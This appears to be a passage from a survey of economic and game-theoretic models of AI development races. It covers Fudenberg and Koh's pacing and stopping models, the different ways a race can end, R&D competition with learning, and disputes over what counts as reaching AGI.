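In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that continuously change the stakes. They ask when firms that care only about profit would pace without a government forcing them to. The paper is dated 24 September 2026, the same month that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing.

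Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability rises at that speed. A firm that pauses can restart at any time, whereas stopping is irreversible in the same economists' *Racing to Ruin* (2026). The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with, and it rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

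There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a shared disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems remain above the threshold until safety catches up.

A firm's profit at any moment is exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability), with α larger than β. The example below uses these values:

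| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | How strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit | 2 |
| β | How strongly its rival's capability lowers its profit | 1 |
| *r* | Discount rate | 3 |
| λ | Hazard rate above the threshold | 0.9 |
| *g* | Speed of the safety threshold | 0.05, 0.5 or 0.9 |

With these numbers, a firm that adds 0.1 to its capability raises its profit by about 22%, and the same increase by its rival lowers the firm's profit by about 10%. If both add 0.1, each earns about 11% more.

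The unit of time is arbitrary, which is the only reason the discount rate of 3 looks so large. If that rate stands for 10% a year, one unit is 30 years, the hazard is 3% a year, and profits grow by 3.3% a year when both firms race. Racing from the threshold then carries a 59% chance of disaster within 30 years.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two profiles, meaning complete plans for both firms. In the racing profile, both always race. The pacing profile depends on the firms' positions:

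- If they are level, they race up to the threshold and then pace along it. If they start slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they start far above it, they race.
- If one is behind, it races to catch up. The leader does whatever is best for itself given that its rival is racing, which may mean pacing, pausing, racing for a while before it pauses, or racing forever.

### Two cutoffs and three regions

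The same formula gives the value of each course. A stream of profit that starts at 1, grows at rate *k* and faces a hazard λ is worth 1/(*r* − *k* + λ).

When both firms race from a tie on the threshold, profits grow at α − β = 1, so each firm's payoff is 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345. When both pace, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no hazard. At *g* = 0.5 the payoff is 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40.

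Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β) and spares it the hazard λ. If λ is less than that reduction in growth, both firms do better by racing, and neither can keep the other at a slower pace. A firm that races from the threshold secures at least 0.345 whatever its rival does.

The second cutoff applies when a leader on the threshold slows down alone while its rival races regardless. If the leader paces briefly before racing again, it avoids the hazard during that time, but its capability stays permanently lower than it would have been. Because its rival has not slowed, the leader loses (1 − *g*)α in profit instead of (1 − *g*)(α − β). The leader still slows down if λ is above (1 − *g*)α.

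Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem divides the possibilities at these two cutoffs:

| Safety speed *g* | Lower cutoff (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Upper cutoff (1 − *g*)α | Payoff from pacing | Payoff from racing | Profiles in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.339 | 0.345 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.476 | 0.345 | Pacing |

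In the top row, safety improves so slowly that firms would rather accept a 3% yearly risk of disaster than wait for it to improve. The firms consider only profit, so they count a disaster only as a loss of their own future earnings. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to society.

The middle row resembles the coordination game from the first section, so persuading each firm that the other will pace could change the outcome even without a penalty.

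"Pacing" in the bottom row means that, of these two profiles, only pacing is an equilibrium. When two level firms are both racing, neither has a reason to slow down alone, since the other would keep raising the frontier. Racing is still not an equilibrium, because the profile also requires a firm with a lead to race when it would rather hold back.

### Where the firms start

Whether the pacing profile leads to pacing depends on where the firms start. If they are level but already above the threshold, a long pause isn't worth it, because their profits stay flat and the hazard continues while they wait. At *g* = 0.5, they pause only if safety would catch up within 0.12 units of time, or less than four years in the yearly terms above. At *g* = 0.9, they would wait about seven years. If safety would take longer than that, they keep racing, even though they would have paced from the threshold.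 An understanding between the firms may therefore be worth much less if they reach it late.

An unequal start can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 and *g* = 0.5. Its payoff, measured against its initial profit, depends on what its rival will do after catching up:

| What the leader does | What follows | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
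| Races at once | Both race forever | 0.345 |
| Paces until its rival catches up | Both pace | 0.370 |
| Paces until its rival catches up | Both race | 0.340 |

Pacing is worthwhile only if the rival will pace in turn. When the lead exceeds about 0.29, the point at which the leader earns roughly 2.4 times as much as its rival, the leader prefers to race permanently even if the rival would pace in turn, because the rival would take so long to catch up.

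In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a close contest makes restraint easier, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' winner-take-all race, a small gap was the most dangerous situation. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can both keep earning once they are tied, so the leader loses far less if its rival catches up.

### How the danger grows

The example has a constant hazard, so crossing the threshold by a little is as dangerous as crossing it by a lot. The theorem also covers hazards that rise with distance from the threshold, as long as the rise does not accelerate. Fudenberg and Koh summarise a rising hazard by its effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as under the rising hazard. They then compare the effective hazard with the two cutoffs.

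Faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favour pacing. So does greater patience if the hazard rises with distance, because the worst risks then come late in the race. With a constant hazard, the racing profile always stops being an equilibrium once *g* is close enough to 1, but it may not if the hazard rises in proportion to distance. In that case, for the values of α, β and *r* used here, racing remains an equilibrium at any *g* if each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard. This is because, when safety nearly keeps up, racing firms pull away from it so slowly that they face little risk for a long time.

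The theorem doesn't cover a hazard that accelerates with distance, so the table doesn't apply if AI is fairly harmless up to some level and then suddenly very dangerous.

### What threats add

Fudenberg and Koh also examined subgame-perfect equilibria, in which firms may respond to the whole history of the race. One example is a grim trigger, where both firms pace until either departs from the path, and then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms tied on the threshold can pace forever exactly when permanent pacing gives a higher payoff than permanent racing. This is the same condition as before, so letting firms respond to history does not widen the range in which they can pace forever. The state already reflects any departure, because a firm that races ahead gains a lead that its rival can see and answer at once.

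With memory, firms can support an equilibrium that gives both a higher payoff than pacing if the hazard is constant and between the two cutoffs, and *r* + λ is less than α. They take turns at risky development, each accepting the danger from the other's turn because its own will come. This creates a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided, so it may be worse for everyone else even though both firms gain. The example doesn't meet the condition, since *r* + λ is 3.9 and α is 2.

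When the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, firms race permanently in every subgame-perfect equilibrium from a tie on the threshold. With α = 2 and β = 1, the discounting condition is that *r* + λ exceeds 5. The case with *g* = 0.05 does not meet this condition. Permanent pacing is still impossible there, but the theorem does not rule out firms holding back some of the time.

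Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper limit on the chance of disaster in all these equilibria, if *r* is greater than α and *g* is above one half. A firm on the threshold can always pause and leave the next move to its rival. A disaster would ruin the rival too, so the rival has reason to be careful, and this guarantees the pausing firm a minimum payoff. The same is true for the rival when the roles are reversed, and repeating the argument raises the minimum. An equilibrium with too much risk would give the firms less than this minimum, so it cannot exist.

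### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability at every moment, but AI companies have unreleased internal models. In a further version, capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk only after a fixed deployment lag *L*. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can then race for a time *L* before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if both firms race from that moment.

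With *g* = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the payoff from secretly racing is

(1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

The first term counts profits while the rival is still pacing, and the second counts profits after the rival responds. With no lag, the sum is 0.345, the ordinary payoff from racing. The sum rises with the lag *L* and reaches 0.40, the payoff from pacing, at a critical lag of about 0.61. If the lag is longer, neither firm can trust the other to pace.

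The critical lag is very sensitive to the hazard. These are the values for *g* = 0.5, with years again based on a discount rate of 10%:

| Hazard rate | Hazard per year | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 1.7% | None |
| 0.55 | 1.8% | 0.04 (15 months) |
| 0.7 | 2.3% | 0.20 (6 years) |
| 0.9 | 3% | 0.61 (18 years) |
| 1 or more | 3.3% or more | Any |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely great enough to make pacing worthwhile. In the bottom row, a firm would not race even if its rival never responded, so pacing does not depend on the threat of a response. Joint racing also remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

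Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress. They suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten or remove the lag.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about openness, but their teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to later information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, visibility deters a firm from breaking away because the other firms can respond. Whether disclosure makes a real race safer depends partly on how quickly developers could act on the information.

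In the lag model, a system is also harmless until its developer deploys it. That is doubtful, and Fudenberg and Koh cite a May 2026 METR report on the risks of AI agents that companies use internally. If unreleased systems are dangerous, secret racing brings risk before profit, which makes it less tempting. But a company could then also cross the threshold without its rival knowing.

### Two firms, known numbers and free development

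The model has only two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also describe competition between the United States and China. If a third firm always raced, then once it reached the frontier, it would determine how far the frontier stood above the threshold, and the other two could no longer reduce the danger by pacing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that firms keep racing when there are more than a certain number of them. But one cannot simply extend the two cutoffs to a third firm, because adding it would change the whole analysis of leader and follower.

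In the model, both firms also know where the safety threshold is and how fast it moves. No measurement of either exists for AI. If one firm believes that *g* is 0.5 and the other believes that it is 0.05, the first is willing to pace and the second will race, even if they agree on everything else. The firms also cannot change *g*, so they can lower the risk only by slowing down, whereas developers in the earlier models chose how careful to be. If safety researchers needed more capable systems to study, pacing might slow the threshold and weaken the case for pacing.

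The model leaves out the expense of development, whose only drawbacks are its effects on the rival and on the hazard. This omission favours racing, and in close cases it decides the result. If development at full speed used up just 2% of profits, and slower development proportionately less, pacing together would be worth more than racing together at *g* = 0.05.

The assumption about growth is harder to defend. For the payoffs to be finite, the discount rate must exceed the growth rate of profits when both firms race. With a discount rate of 10% a year, profits in a joint race must grow by less than 10% a year over the long run. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate any of the model's parameters from data, so readers can use the model to see which comparisons matter, but not to determine which row of the table describes the AI industry today.

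Profits, leads and risks all change during this race, but both firms know the rules governing these changes from the start. If AI systems started speeding up their own development, the top speed of 1 would no longer hold. A modeller could allow for this by adding a state with a higher top speed and a known probability of reaching it, but would have to choose that speed and probability before the race began.

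## Races whose end is random, unknown or absent

Han and colleagues' developers know exactly how many rounds of work the race takes. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing have no finish line and compete until a disaster stops them, if one ever does. This assumption matters a great deal, because a change in how the race ends can make pacing possible or impossible even if every payoff stays the same. Modellers use five kinds of ending, shown here with invented examples:

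| Ending | What the developers know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A known last round | The date of the end | A treaty halts all training of larger models on a fixed day |
| A random stop with known odds | The chance that each round is the last | Every year there is a 20% chance that governments halt development |
| A finish line at an unknown distance | That a breakthrough ends the race, but not how much work it will take | The first company to automate AI research wins |
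| No finish line | That somebody will be ahead at any time, but never for good | Companies release better models every year, indefinitely |
| An end the players choose | That the race lasts until they decide to stop | Two companies each decide when to stop building larger models |

People also dispute what counts as winning, but the examples below take that as settled.

### A known last round

Suppose two developers play this prisoner's dilemma ten times, and both know that there are ten rounds:

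| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In round 10 there are no later rounds to influence, so both developers race, as they would in a single prisoner's dilemma. Both know this in round 9. Pacing in round 9 cannot persuade the rival to pace in round 10, so they race in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each developer ends up with 10 points, when pacing throughout would have given each of them 30.

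A race of a thousand rounds unravels in the same way. It does so even if the developers don't know exactly when it will end, as long as they both know a date by which it must be over. A forum post, *How do we really escape Prisoners’ Dilemmas?*, describes the unravelling as evolution. A player who copies the opponent's last move does worse than one who does the same but defects in the last round, who in turn does worse than one who defects in the last two rounds, and so on. In theory, then, a treaty that ends the race on a fixed date could weaken voluntary restraint in the years before that date.

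The argument requires each developer to reason through every round and to trust the other to do the same, which people often don't do. The entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes informal experiments that Raiffa ran around 1951, in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as backward induction predicts.

### A random stop with known odds

Now suppose that after every round the race continues with probability δ and otherwise ends. No round is certain to be the last, so backward induction has nowhere to start. Let both developers follow the grim trigger from the previous section, pacing until either of them races and then racing forever. A developer who keeps pacing expects

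3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A developer who races now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, so it expects

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that pacing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is the one-off gain from racing (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs from racing against a pacing rival and against a racing one (5 − 1).

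| Chance of stopping each round | Payoff from pacing together | Payoff from racing against a pacing rival | Confidence in the rival needed for pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 5.7 | Pacing doesn't pay |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 40% | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 15 | 9 | 14% |

A 20% chance of stopping therefore permits cooperation, and a 60% chance does not. The last column covers the possibility that the rival races from the start. At a 20% chance of stopping, pacing gains 6 points if the rival also follows the grim trigger and loses 1 point if the rival races, so pacing is worthwhile if the first case is at least one-sixth as likely as the second. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Racing from the start remains an equilibrium whatever the chance of stopping.

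Even with a 60% chance of stopping, the developers could still take turns, with one racing while the other paces. The developer whose turn it is to pace gets 0 now but may get 5 in the next round, and its expected total is 2.4. If it raced instead, and both kept racing from then on, it would expect 1.7. Taking turns works whenever δ is at least 0.25, but it does little for safety because one developer is racing in every round.

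Impatience and slow detection both make pacing harder to sustain. If developers also multiply payoffs by 0.9 for each round they wait, pacing requires a continuation probability of at least 0.56, because 0.56 × 0.9 is about 0.5. If a developer can race for *k* rounds before its rival detects it and responds, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. When the race has a 20% chance of stopping each round, pacing can be sustained with a delay of three rounds (0.8³ = 0.51) but not four (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

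The derivation assumes that the odds never change and that every round starts afresh. In an actual race, a lead carries over from one round to the next, as it does in the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. An unsafe developer advances 1.5 steps a round and a safe one advances 1, and there is a final prize of 100 as well as the income from each round. The 0.5 threshold doesn't apply to such a game, because the value of racing depends on who is ahead.

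Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, tested whether the type of ending affects how people play. Eighty students played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for at least 22 rounds. Their payoffs put the threshold at (1000 − 800)/(1000 − 350), or about 0.31.

| What the students knew about the ending | Cooperation in the first 22 rounds |
|---|---|
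| The game ends after round 22 | 42% |
| The game lasts at least 22 rounds | 51% |
| After round 22, it continues with probability 1/6 | 60% |
| After round 22, it continues with probability 5/6 | 61% |

The two groups with a random ending cooperated almost equally often, although in theory they should have behaved quite differently, since 1/6 is below the threshold and 5/6 is above it. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, but with ten pairs in each group only a large difference would have been. The clearest effect was a fall in cooperation over the last three rounds among students who knew when the game would end. Normann and Wallace also cite Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich, who objected that students know no experiment can go on forever, so backward induction still applies to a random ending. In a 2011 version of the study, longer expected games did raise cooperation,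 and Normann and Wallace suggested that people need practice before backward induction has much effect on their play.

Other experiments support the theory better. Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found that a chance of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism. A survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, concluded that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that this does not ensure cooperation. Their own experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2007), showed that a stricter condition, risk dominance, does not ensure it either. In the table of stopping odds, risk dominance means that a developer needs no more than 50% confidence in its rival, so it holds when the chance of stopping is 40% or less. Martínez-Martínez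 and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that cooperation fell as groups grew, even when they kept the threshold constant.

### A finish line at an unknown distance

If developers don't know how far away the finish is, they can learn about it as they go. Suppose two firms are trying a new method that they think has a 60% chance of being able to produce AGI. Each firm has a 20% chance of success every year if the method can produce AGI, and no chance if it can't.

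A year without success is evidence against the method. Out of 100 such projects, 60 would have a method that works, and in about 38 of these both firms would still fail in the first year. Both firms would also fail in the other 40, because the method doesn't work. After a year of failure, the chance that the method works is therefore 38/(38 + 40), or 49%. The chance falls to 38% after two years, 28% after three and 20% after four.

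Now suppose each year of work costs a firm 1 and success is worth 20, split equally if several firms succeed in the same year. A firm should leave once its expected winnings for the coming year fall below 1. It has no reason to wait for better prospects, because its confidence that the method works can only fall until someone succeeds.

| Firms | Belief in the method after one failed year | Firms give up after |
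|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 7 years |
| 2 | 49% | 4 years |
| 4 | 38% | 2 years |

Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, studied this process with firms that can also vary how much they invest. The longer firms go without success, the more pessimistic they become, so they invest less and may leave the race. For a given belief, each firm tends to invest more when it has more competitors. But beliefs change at different speeds in races of different sizes, so Malueg and Tsutsui could not conclude that investment is always higher at every date in a race with more firms. In the example, four firms do more work than two in the first two years but none in the third.

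Results often arrive some time after the spending. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) found that without this delay, firms invest at a constant rate until their shared belief reaches a threshold, and then stop forever. With a long enough delay, investment declines and firms take breaks. A company that pauses its spending on AI might therefore only be waiting for the results of its last project.

A rival's partial success also carries information. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, Choi (1991) pointed out that such a success is bad news for a firm because the rival is now ahead, but good news because the problem may be easier than the firm thought. Suppose a step is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% yearly chance of success, or hard, with a 5% chance. If a rival completes it within a year, the probability that it is easy rises from 50% to 80%. Ignoring what the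 firm has learned from its own attempts, its chance of completing the step in the next year rises from 12.5% to 17%. Competitors were in this position when OpenAI released o1. Choi suggests that this effect might explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation, since keeping a success secret also keeps rivals from learning that success is possible.

AI developers have more information than the firms in these models, including benchmark scores and scaling laws. A year without AGI could therefore make them more optimistic if performance improved faster than they expected.

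Effort also depends on who is ahead. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which luck affects progress and firms respond to each other along the way. The leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Suppose, as an invented example, that a prize of 10 goes to the first firm to make two breakthroughs. If each firm has made one, the next breakthrough decides the race, so each has 10 at stake. Suppose this position is worth only 3 to each firm, because both spend heavily trying to win. If only A has made a breakthrough, A gets 10 by making the next one and falls to 3 if B makes it, so A has 7 at stake. B has only 3 at stake, because it gets 3 by drawing level and nothing by losing. Firms with more at stake try harder, so A outspends B, and both spend most when each has made one breakthrough.

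Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race. In other models the follower hardly matters. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, showed that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition can affect its behaviour only in the first stage. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg and three colleagues (1983), a firm that is behind competes only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

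Doraszelski (2003) objected that such models cannot explain the race to sequence the human genome. They predict that a competitor who is behind will give way to the leader, but Celera Genomics started behind the public Human Genome Project and completed a draft before it, in 2000. The same objection applies to using these models to predict that smaller AI companies will drop out.

### No finish line

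*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models a race with no end. Two firms keep innovating, and the state of the race is how many more innovations one has made than the other. This gap changes partly by chance and partly through the firms' efforts. Hörner found that competition is not generally fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead, and also when it is behind, to regain the lead and keep its rival from getting out of reach.

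To see how this can happen, suppose a firm gives up the chase once it is two innovations behind. The values of each position are invented:

| Position | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Two ahead | 100 |
| One ahead | 60 |
| Level | 35 |
| One behind | 20 |
| Two behind | 10 |

When the firms are level, the next innovation takes one of them to 60 and the other to 20, so each has 40 at stake, for a total of 80. When one firm is ahead, it has 65 at stake (100 − 35) and its rival has 25 (35 − 10), for a total of 90. If effort rises in proportion to the stakes, the firms' total effort is higher when one is ahead. In the race to two breakthroughs, the combined stakes were 20 when the firms were level and 10 when one was ahead, because the tie came one step before the end. In a perpetual race, a tie can come at any time, and breaking it may settle very little.

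Hörner's result does not hold in every race without a finish. In a working paper on rivalry for relative position, Rasmusen found that the leader works harder than the follower, but that both work hardest when they are even. So even if we knew that the AI race had no finish, we could not tell from that alone whether a narrowing gap would speed it up or slow it down.

Hörner's model includes no disaster, so it has no direct implications for safety. But it raises doubt about whether a leader would spend a large lead on precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. That leader needs to win only once, whereas a leader who expects the contest to continue may prefer to use its lead to discourage its rivals permanently. Models with a single finish leave out this motive. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 model of two countries, assumes that the race stops when one player develops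 superintelligence, and lists a race that continues afterwards as a possible extension.

### An end the players choose

Developers may also be able to end the race themselves, by deploying a system that settles it or by agreeing to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the deployment of AGI as an investment that a firm can delay, at the risk that its rival moves first. Because the winner takes nearly everything, waiting loses most of its value. Firms always deploy earlier than would be best for society, and in what the paper calls the "suicide region" they rush to deploy even though they expect a loss from doing so. Verifying AGI research slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable.

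*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the decision to stop. It opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one.

Their model has two firms whose technology advances at the same constant speed until they stop. A firm that stops can never restart, but it keeps earning from what it has already built. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and exists only while that technology is advancing, so the danger ends once both firms stop. This is equivalent to a model in which crossing some threshold level of technology ruins both firms. The firms don't know where the threshold is, but they know the odds of crossing it at each step.

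Suppose each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.3 a year, and the hazard after *t* years is 0.05*t*. Another month of development adds about 2.5% to everything the firm will earn from then on, but might also destroy all of it:

| Year | Gain from another month | Risk of disaster in that month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 2.5% | 3.75% |

A firm whose rival has already stopped should keep scaling until year 6, when the proportional gain from scaling no longer exceeds the hazard. The discount rate does not affect this stopping time, because the gain and the hazard are both proportions of the same future earnings.

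When both firms are still active and can see each other stop, they also stop at year 6. Neither continues past that point, because a firm that stops then knows that its rival will see this and, as the only firm still active, will prefer to stop too. This argument extends to any number of firms. Neither firm stops earlier, because its rival would continue to year 6 anyway, and the firm that stopped would fall behind while still facing the danger.

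The chance of disaster before they stop is 1 − exp(−0.025 × 6²), or 59%. If each firm's progress also lowers its rival's profits at a rate of 0.1 a year, joint development raises profits at a rate of only 0.2. The firms would then earn most by stopping together at year 4, with a 33% chance of disaster. They can't reach this outcome even with perfect information, because a firm that has stopped for good can't punish a rival that continues.

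In this example the gain from scaling does not depend on the rival's position, so there is only one possible end date. In general, Fudenberg and Koh derive an earliest and a latest date for the final stop. The earliest is when a firm would stop if its rival were still at the starting point. The latest is when one of two level firms would stop if it expected the other to stop at that moment. In one of their examples, firms compete for shares of a growing market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises at a rate of 0.4 a year. If each firm always got half the market, they would stop after 1.0 years. If shares instead depend on relative technology, with each unit of lead multiplying the ratio of the firms' shares by about 2.7, the final stop comes between years 1.9 and 3.5.

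### Slow news of a stop

Fudenberg and Koh then let news of a stop arrive after a random delay. Their example has a constant hazard of 1 a year, a discount rate of 0.1, a gain of 0.5 from a firm's own progress and a loss of 0.25 from its rival's. The hazard is higher than the gain from the beginning, so firms that could see each other would stop at once. These are the payoffs, with current yearly profits counted as 1:

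| Average delay | Stopping first | Following a rival that has just stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |

Stopping together is worth 10, and racing until disaster is worth 1.2. If the average delay is longer than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing until disaster, so there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

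But each firm would rather stop second, since the first to stop loses ground until its rival learns that it has stopped. The result is a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in. Faster news reduces the advantage of stopping second, while the loss from racing on together stays the same, so the firms give in sooner. When news is fast enough, the expected distance they race past the point where they would have stopped under perfect information is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

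Fifteen years is an implausibly long time to hide a halt in AI development, but that figure depends on an extreme hazard of 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. If the hazard is only just above the gain of 0.5, the critical delay falls to about five years.

### Doubt about the rival

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and measure trust by the odds that a rival is rational. Their thresholds divide trust into three zones. With the same values as before and an average delay of two years, the zones are as follows, with odds converted into probabilities:

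| Belief that the rival is rational | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms stop at once, or both firms race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Rational firms can still stop at once, and there is a limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever |

In the lowest zone, a firm won't stop because it is too likely to be the only one that does. In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop on the same date, but it won't stop first. In the highest zone, it will stop first if its rival seems likely enough to hold out. The upper limit on how often two rational firms race forever in that zone falls quickly as each becomes more confident that its rival is rational. The limit is 40% when each firm thinks its rival is 25% likely to be rational, and about 4% when each thinks its rival is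 50% likely to be.

These thresholds are low because the hazard is so high that even a small chance of ending it is worth a lot. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the middle zone disappears, and both firms race until disaster unless each believes its rival is at least 38% likely to be rational.

More transparency can make matters worse in this model. Suppose the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09 to 1, or about 8%, and rational firms are supposed to stop on an agreed date. A firm could instead keep racing until it hears that its rival has stopped. If the rival never stops, this saves the firm 0.44, the difference between racing alongside it and being left behind. If the rival is rational, the firm loses something by prolonging the danger:

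| Average delay | Loss from waiting if the rival is rational | Loss × 0.09 | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.4 | 0.48 | Stops on the agreed date |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 0.28 | Waits for news |

With a one-year delay, the weighted loss is less than 0.44, so each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped. Neither stops first, and both race until disaster. A firm is willing to stop first only if the average delay is below about seven months. As better monitoring shortens the delay, the chance that the firms stop therefore disappears at about 28 months and returns only below about seven. The improvement is slight at first, since two rational firms with a six-month delay could still race forever up to 90% of the time.

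This reversal occurs only when trust is very low. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the belief that the rival is rational must lie between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never makes stopping impossible. A regulator relying on monitoring would still need to know roughly how much the companies trusted each other.

### Dangers that outlast the race

The stopping rule assumes that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh also considered a risk that remains after both firms stop and depends on the most advanced technology anyone has built. A firm then compares the gain from scaling with λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ is the current hazard, λ′ is its rate of increase and *r* is the discount rate. In the example with a hazard of 0.05*t*, a discount rate of 0.1 gives 0.05/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.125, at year 6. This is well below the gain of 0.3 and keeps falling, so a firm that would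 have stopped at year 6 now never stops, because it already faces so much danger that a little more hardly matters. Greater danger therefore makes firms race longer in this version, although it makes them stop sooner in the original.

Whether a stop is permanent matters just as much. If firms could restart, the latest date for stopping would no longer hold. The threat of restarting could keep both firms racing past that date, or it could support an agreement to stop earlier, since each firm could again punish the other. Amodei and Hassabis were discussing a pause, which is reversible.

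In the model, both firms also know the hazard and agree about it, which AI companies do not. Suppose one firm, the optimist, believes that the hazard is 0.02*t*, while its rival, the pessimist, is sure that it is 0.05*t*. The optimist plans to stop at year 15, when its estimate reaches 0.3. The pessimist's estimate reaches 0.3 at year 6, but the firm gains nothing by stopping then, because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. It would do better to keep level until the optimist stops. If the pessimist is right, the chance of reaching year 15 without a disaster is about 0.4%.

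## When it is not settled what counts as winning

Real developers have not agreed on what they are trying to be first at. In the models so far, developers would all recognise a win, just as two chess players would both recognise checkmate. They may not know who will build AGI first or how long it will take, but a modeller can represent those doubts with probabilities.

Suppose lab A is better at automating AI research and lab B is better at automating office work. A has a 70% chance of winning if winning means automating AI research, and a 40% chance if it means outperforming people at most paid work. If a fair coin toss decided between these criteria, A's chance would be 55%, and the game would be fully specified again. But if one of the labs, a court or a government chooses the criterion, that choice is a move by someone with an interest in the result. If nobody chooses, both labs can claim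 to have won.

### Attempts to define the finish

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI (2025) repeated the definition in a letter defending its restructuring. The definition doesn't say how to measure "most". If a system outperforms people in 60% of occupations, but these account for only 40% of wages, it is AGI when work is measured by occupations but not when it is measured by wages.

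For years, a large contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on what counted as AGI. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft also came to depend on AGI. If OpenAI owes Microsoft 20 a year until AGI arrives, declaring it a year earlier saves OpenAI 20 and costs Microsoft 20, regardless of what the system can do. The two companies therefore had opposing interests in how AGI was defined.

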